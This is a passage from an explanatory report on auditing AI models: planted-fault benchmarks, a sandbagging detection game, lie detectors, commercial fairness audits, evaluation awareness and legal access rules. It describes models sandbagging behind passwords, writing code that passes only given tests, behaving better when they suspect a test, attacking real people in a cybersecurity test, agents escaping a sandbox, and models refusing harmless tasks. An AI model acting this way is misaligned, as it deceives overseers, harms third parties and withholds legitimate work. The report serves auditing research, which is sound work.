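How a model learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. In the second group, nine of twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

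Text completion succeeded 83% to 87% of the time on the models trained on documents. A model recently trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour can easily produce another when asked to continue raw text. Text completion may therefore be recovering the training material more than detecting the behaviour, and a model that acquired an unwanted behaviour in some other way would have no such documents to reproduce.

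Tools that read or change the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group. On models with the stricter concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One reason is that the investigator followed false leads. Steering towards honesty, for example, often made models confess to faults they didn't have.

Investigators also failed to use good evidence. In one case, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The model's hidden habit was to write code that passes only the given tests, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered text completion without ready-made prompts, the investigator never used it.

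User sampling helped the investigator identify the behaviour of the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. The tool produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations of the two versions with milder concealment training, but rarely did so with chat alone.

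Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and one correct guess in ten counts as a success. Its success rates therefore can't show how often the same investigator would report a fault in a model that has none.

### Models that hide an ability

A model is sandbagging if it hides its abilities during a test. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score may lead a company to release a model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic organised to test whether auditors can detect sandbagging.

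A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers verify that the ability was still there. The other three performed at their full ability, but the red team gave two of them odd, harmless habits to arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models. It could read the models' test answers, try different prompts and inspect activations, so it had more than black-box access. In a second phase, it got another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models.

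The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team was right only about Oak. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", the worse of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, it was right about two of the five models, Cedar and Maple, but changed its correct answer on Oak to a wrong one. Calling all five models honest would have been right three times. The stated probabilities may be exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

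Reading the answers failed because Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, and its wrong answers looked to the team like honest mistakes. Prompting also failed, because honest models improved too, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. The team could not distinguish these gains from a sandbagger's.

The team's most instructive mistake was about Yew, a copy of the small model they had received as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. The team saw what looked like a large model with poor results and concluded that it was deliberately underperforming. A statistical comparison of the two models' answers, like the tests for a substituted model, would probably have shown that they matched, but the rules forbade the team to work out which models the five came from.

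The blue team did better in an easier practice game with two sandbaggers. Both had been trained on answers from a model instructed to underperform, and one made plainly deliberate mistakes. The team caught that one, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the honest models.

### One worked example

Fine-tuning on a single correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, was the most effective method. It brought both sandbaggers at least up to the performance they showed with the password. The team saw this for Cedar during the game but ran out of time for Oak, and researchers confirmed Oak's result afterwards. Fine-tuning raised Oak's score by about 35 points, compared with only 13 for the password.

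The same training also improved some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. On a tic-tac-toe test, nearly every model scored almost 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. A developer can fine-tune every model on the tasks being tested and then measure its ability, without working out which models were sandbagging. Training on other tasks isn't enough, since it didn't bring out the ability that Oak was hiding. An outside auditor who can only query the model has to put a worked example in the prompt instead, and the blue team found such prompts unreliable.

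### An exchange rate between access, data and computing power

If a company refuses to show its model's internals, an auditor might ask for more queries instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how well extra queries make up for missing access. The auditor in their experiments is a small neural network that learns from labelled examples. They varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, the number of queries it received, and its size, which was their measure of computing power.

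In the first task, the auditor estimated the fairness gap of small classifiers using 4 to 100 queries. With an auditor network of at least moderate size, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger auditor network reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Access to scores and internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because the fairness gap depends only on the outputs.

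In the second task, a dishonest provider answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. For example, the provider of a loan classifier might be asked about an applicant the model rejects and return its approval of a similar applicant. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the auditor gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50.

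With only yes/no decisions, the auditor stayed at 0.50 however many queries it had. On average, access to the score behind the decision added 0.08, access to the last internal layer 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input another 0.05. That layer helps because it still contains traces of the input that the provider really used. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

The 0.50 applies to an auditor who judges each answer separately and knows nothing else about the model. An auditor who compares answers with a private list of correct ones, or looks for contradictions between related applicants, has other evidence. The simulated provider also helped the auditor by handing over the real activations for the substituted input, whereas a provider willing to falsify answers might falsify the activations too.

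### Detecting lies with more transcripts or more access

The third task was to recognise lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models were asked whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The auditor saw the question and reply but not the instructions. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four models for the largest auditor network.

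| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The above and one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The auditor needed 1,800 labelled transcripts to reach an accuracy of 0.85 with text alone, but only 560 when it also had word probabilities. Grey-box access therefore reduced the number of labelled transcripts needed for that accuracy by a factor of about three.

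On average, 100 transcripts with one internal layer gave better results than 3,000 without, so extra transcripts could not make up for the missing layer within the range tested. But for Mistral's model, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave slightly better results than 100 with an internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the auditor network 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the average over the four models.

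I think text can reveal more than the first row suggests. The auditor network received little more than a compressed count of the words in the question and reply. The lies were false answers about cities, animals, chemical elements and similar subjects, and an auditor who looked up the facts could have recognised nearly all of them. Goyal and colleagues also say that other methods may do better with the same resources.

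### Why internals helped in some studies and not in others

Some faults are fully visible in the outputs. If a stroke model underestimates the risk for a group of patients, enough queries about such patients will show it, and having the weights would only give the auditor another way to calculate the same predictions. Sandbagging and lying are different because the auditor has to find out why an answer is wrong. A model that can't solve a problem and one that holds back can give the same wrong answer. The auditor then needs other evidence, such as activations, fine-tuning or the model's answers in other circumstances.

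Concealment also affects the comparison. Nobody hid the flaws in the stroke models, which appeared in every relevant query. In the sandbagging game, the red team could train its models to defeat methods based on outputs, but the rules forbade training them to defeat methods based on internals. A detector based on activations gave consistently high scores to Cedar, whose answers had fooled the blue team. The detector might have done worse against a red team without that restriction. Some of the odd habits the red team planted had already caused false alarms in it.

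The auditor's skill can matter more than either. The blue team saw the warning about Cedar but didn't trust it. In AuditBench, a fairly small model had to work out which strange features were worth following up, while Liu and Yang used a much stronger model and let it write its own analysis code. Even that model's performance depended on its instructions. In their simulated study, Astra at first declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually because the request left something undefined. After the researchers added a paragraph telling it to choose a reasonable interpretation and give its best estimate, it declined none of 24.

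An experiment may find no benefit from access to a model's internals because the auditor couldn't use them, or a large benefit because the black-box auditor had too little to work with. The comparison is fairest when both auditors have the same computing tools and time, as in Liu and Yang's studies, but those studies covered only small models with at most a few dozen inputs.

### From planted faults to natural ones

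Planted faults are usually larger and more clear-cut than those a model picks up by accident. Most of the flaws in the stroke models shifted the log-odds by a full unit, and the only one that Astra missed was the smallest reversal. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that may make the model easier to audit than one whose faults developed gradually. But few accidental faults would be as hard to find as Cedar's, because nobody would have trained the model to hide them.

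Experimenters also don't always plant the fault they intended. Nusrat and Nusrat wanted their triggers to depend on the size of the tumour region. One network learned to respond to that size almost only when the jawbone lay outside the region, so its fault was rarer and more complicated than planned. An audit that described the intended trigger would have been partly wrong about this network.

Their first set of networks also had a fault that nobody had planted, which came from gaps in the training data. When a request's only problem was a missing anatomical structure, the protocol required a physicist, but the networks sent about a quarter of these requests to automated planning. Claude Opus 5.5 examined the weights and correctly reported the planted fault in each network but didn't mention the unplanted one, so a study that scored only the planted fault would have recorded a complete success.

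The lie detectors provide the clearest measurement of the difference. With full access and all the training transcripts, they reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from, but 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, in which a model gives a wrong answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, two of the three detectors tested did no better than guessing. Training on more examples of the first kind often worsened results on the others. These other lies also came from experiments, but the detectors hadn't learned from them, and an auditor looking for natural faults is in the same position.

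Auditors had more trouble clearing healthy models than finding planted faults. Nusrat and Nusrat's auditor, working from the weights, cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for a verdict. The blue team in the sandbagging game at first suspected all three honest models, and Astra listed problems in nearly every audit of an unaltered stroke model. Before using one of these methods on a real model, an auditor can run it on a few comparable models that have passed thorough testing. The more alarms it raises on those, the weaker the evidence from an alarm on the real model.

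## Audits of systems in use

Auditors of commercial systems mostly use questions whose answers they already know, because nobody plants faults in these systems for outsiders to find. This lets auditors count errors without knowing how the provider built the system.

### Commercial face classifiers

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph in *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, because existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. Each service was right for about 88% or more of the photographs overall, but the highest error rate among the three was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

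In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the services again after all three companies had released new versions. The error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of these women. The difference suggests that publicity led the three companies to act, although five companies are too few to be sure. The follow-up used the same photographs as the first audit, so a company could have tuned its service to them.

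### A language model on consumer devices

Apple ships a language model with about 3 billion weights on its devices and lets other companies build it into their apps. In August 2026, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu audited it on an ordinary laptop through the public interface (*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*). They chose the version that app developers can use because Apple's published results describe specialised versions that outsiders can't test. Apps usually show the model's answers directly to users, with no server checking them first.

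The model gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted answers scoring 80 or more as confident. On 2,900 factual questions, 67.9% of its answers were confident and wrong. Its average confidence score was 98.8. Three open models of similar size gave confident wrong answers to between 36% and 66% of the questions, but they ran on servers, so the comparison is not exact.

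Another 110 questions had false premises, for example by asking about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model confidently made up an answer to 69% of them, compared with 7% to 26% for the other models. It also refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts, while the others refused none. Apple offers a more permissive setting, but it changed the result for only one of 304 texts. A stricter setting would probably have caused more of these refusals, and a looser one would have encouraged more invented answers.

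### Warning signs and repeated questions

Pandey and colleagues found that the visible features of an answer would give a user little help in spotting these errors. They compared 858 right and 2,161 wrong answers, all confident, on 15 such features, including length, readability and hedging words. A classifier trained on these features had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

They also tested signals that an app could compute, using trivia questions and school maths problems. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

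| Signal | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging relative to checking in the model's reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Both of these combined | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the answer | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Only the last signal worked reasonably well on both tasks. Length helped with maths, probably because harder problems need longer working, but was useless for trivia.

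The researchers then built a wrapper that asks each question five times and withholds the answer if the replies disagree too much. Without the wrapper, the model answered 44 of 103 factual questions correctly (43%). With it, the model answered only 29 questions, 24 of them correctly (83%), so users lost about 20 correct answers. Because only 29 answers remained, the 95% interval for their error rate is wide, from about 6% to 36%. On 76 questions with false premises, the model confidently invented answers 57 times without the wrapper and twice with it.

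Asking five times takes five times the computation, which drains the battery and can slow the app. An app could ask repeatedly only when a mistake would have serious consequences. Pandey and colleagues tested the wrapper at only one setting and did not record the operating system version. Apple can update the model at any time, so users can't tell whether these figures apply to the version on their device.

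### A fairness audit with a few hundred queries

*Audit Me If You Can*, published in January 2026, examined OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on a task related to screening job applicants. The model read short biographies, guessed each person's occupation and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The audit tested whether these scores were equally informative for men and women. For each sex, it calculated the probability that a real nurse, for example, gets a higher "nurse" score than someone in another occupation. If this probability is 0.95 for women and 0.92 for men, the gap is 0.03.

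The method adapts Yan and Zhang's search for the extreme models that fit the answers so far:

1. The auditor queries a small sample that includes both groups.
2. The auditor trains two small language models as surrogates. Both must roughly reproduce the scores seen so far, but training pushes one towards the largest possible gap and the other towards the smallest.
3. The auditor queries the biographies on which the two surrogates disagree most, then retrains them. This narrows the range of gaps that still fit the answers.
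4. The auditor stops when the range is narrow enough and reports its midpoint.

On the commercial model, the method needed about 340 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while random sampling with fixed shares of each group needed about 1,750, roughly five times as many. During the first 100 or so queries, however, the method did worse than random sampling. The paper also reports a 41-fold reduction, from 5,956 queries to 144, but that was on a hate-speech classifier in which the researchers had planted a large bias.

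GPT-4.1-mini's true gaps were about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor with an error of 0.02 might report no gap where one exists. The paper also gives results for a looser error target of 0.05, but an auditor could have met that target by reporting zero without sending any queries.

The researchers could see when the error fell below 0.02 because they knew the true gap. A real auditor has only the range between the two surrogates' estimates. In the hate-speech test, this range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs greatly from the surrogates. Retraining the surrogates also takes considerable computing power, which the saved queries may not justify if the audited model is cheap to query.

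Regulators may only need to know whether a fairness gap exceeds a legal limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but the test was often inconclusive when the gap was close to the limit.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a face classifier, a language model can detect signs that a situation is staged. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it reliably follows its intended goals.

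In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and watched for sabotage of safety research. The four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were easier to test than later models because they could not reliably distinguish the simulation from real use.

Suppose an auditor runs 500 scenarios and sees no bad behaviour, but the model classifies 480 of them as likely tests. If it rarely classifies real use this way, only the other 20 runs resemble real use. With no failures in 20 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The auditor would need about 7,500 runs to get 300 that the model doesn't classify as likely tests, and even those might differ from real use in other ways. The model may also classify a run as a likely test without stating this in its reasoning,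 which many providers don't show to outsiders.

A search for failures can lose even more of its value if faulty models behave well whenever they detect signs of a test. If they detect such signs in 96% of searches, the earlier search catches only about 3% of faulty models instead of 80%. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 49%, instead of to 17%.

These calculations assume the worst case, and the 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 fits it. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing so, and even if it does believe so, it may not act differently. Mythos 5.2 may also raise that possibility with real users, in which case the tests would resemble real use in this respect. The figure comes from AISI's alignment scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would suspect a test when asked a trivia question.

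### Measuring the effect on behaviour

An auditor can measure part of the effect of test awareness by telling the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment needed only queries, but it covered one task and one line of text, and the author calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some runs without the line, so the 34% may be lower than its rate in real use.

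Developers can also look inside the model. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did little to estimate how these choices changed the model's behaviour, or even whether they made it look better or worse.

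During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model says it is in a simulation.

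Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### The dispute over access

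Problems like these have intensified an older dispute over how much access auditors should have. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Someone with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, while an outsider has to guess. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working them out on open models, whose weights they could see, and then trying them on the closed ones.

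Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. An auditor with access to the activations can also train classifiers to recover the user's politics from them. If the classifiers fail, the model is unlikely to be using this information. This is stronger evidence than a set of clean examples, although a better classifier might still succeed.

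Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor can't test a model separately from the filters around it, and usually can't tell a developer what caused a failure. They worry that weak audits can do harm by creating false trust, and that today's limited access could become the permanent standard.

Cen and Alur argue that every audit needs at least black-box access, though they agree that it isn't always sufficient. Queries give direct evidence about the finished model and can test situations that have not yet occurred. The same test also works on models with different designs, so a regulator can compare companies and repeat an audit after an update without devising a new method.

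They acknowledge that queries can't reveal the developers' intentions or how carefully they worked, which can matter in court. They propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test to decide case by case what else an auditor needs. The regulator first decides which claim to presume true, who has to disprove it and how many mistaken verdicts are acceptable. If queries can't provide enough evidence to meet that standard, the auditor has a specific reason to ask for more.

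Both papers therefore reject audits that rely only on documents, and they disagree mainly about what access auditors should get by default. The experiments with planted faults support deciding access case by case, because internal access helped much more with detecting lies than with measuring a fairness gap.

### Confidentiality

Companies object that wider access could expose trade secrets and personal data. People could also misuse a leaked model. Black-box access reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary interfaces to extract training data and to train competing models on the answers.

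Casper and colleagues believe that companies can manage the risks of deeper access:

- An auditor can run white-box tests through a special interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. One version gives the auditor a mock model to develop the tests on, and the company then runs them on the real one.
- Auditors can work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.
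- Contracts and laws can punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

Designing the special interface is still an open research problem, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal numbers. The company and the auditor would also need someone to settle disputes over particular requests.

When a company sets the terms of an investigation, outside access can be very narrow. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They weren't allowed to query the main model involved,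 so they lacked even black-box access to it.

### Access under the law

The European Commission has the strongest legal right of access described here. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks), either to check legal compliance when the provider's documents are not enough or to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

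The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access is grounds for a fine. But the article gives no right of access to journalists, academics or customers, who still depend on whatever the provider offers.

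New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires audits but gives outsiders no general right to query a model. Employers can't use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary is public. The auditor must report how often the tool selects people of each sex, race or ethnicity, and combination of these, and compare the rates as ratios. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, for example, the ratio for women is 0.75.

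Cen and Alur explain that auditors must normally use records of real applicants, and may use invented ones only if there are too few real records for a statistically significant result. The required figures therefore can't distinguish bias in the tool from differences between the applicants. An auditor could separate the two by submitting the same application under two names. The rules also forbid auditors to infer missing details such as race, as the lending audit did from surnames. Auditors must instead leave out applicants who didn't provide those details.

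In Britain, AISI relies on companies' cooperation to test models before release. It tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic had refused it early access to Mythos 5.1 (Ticong, September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times).
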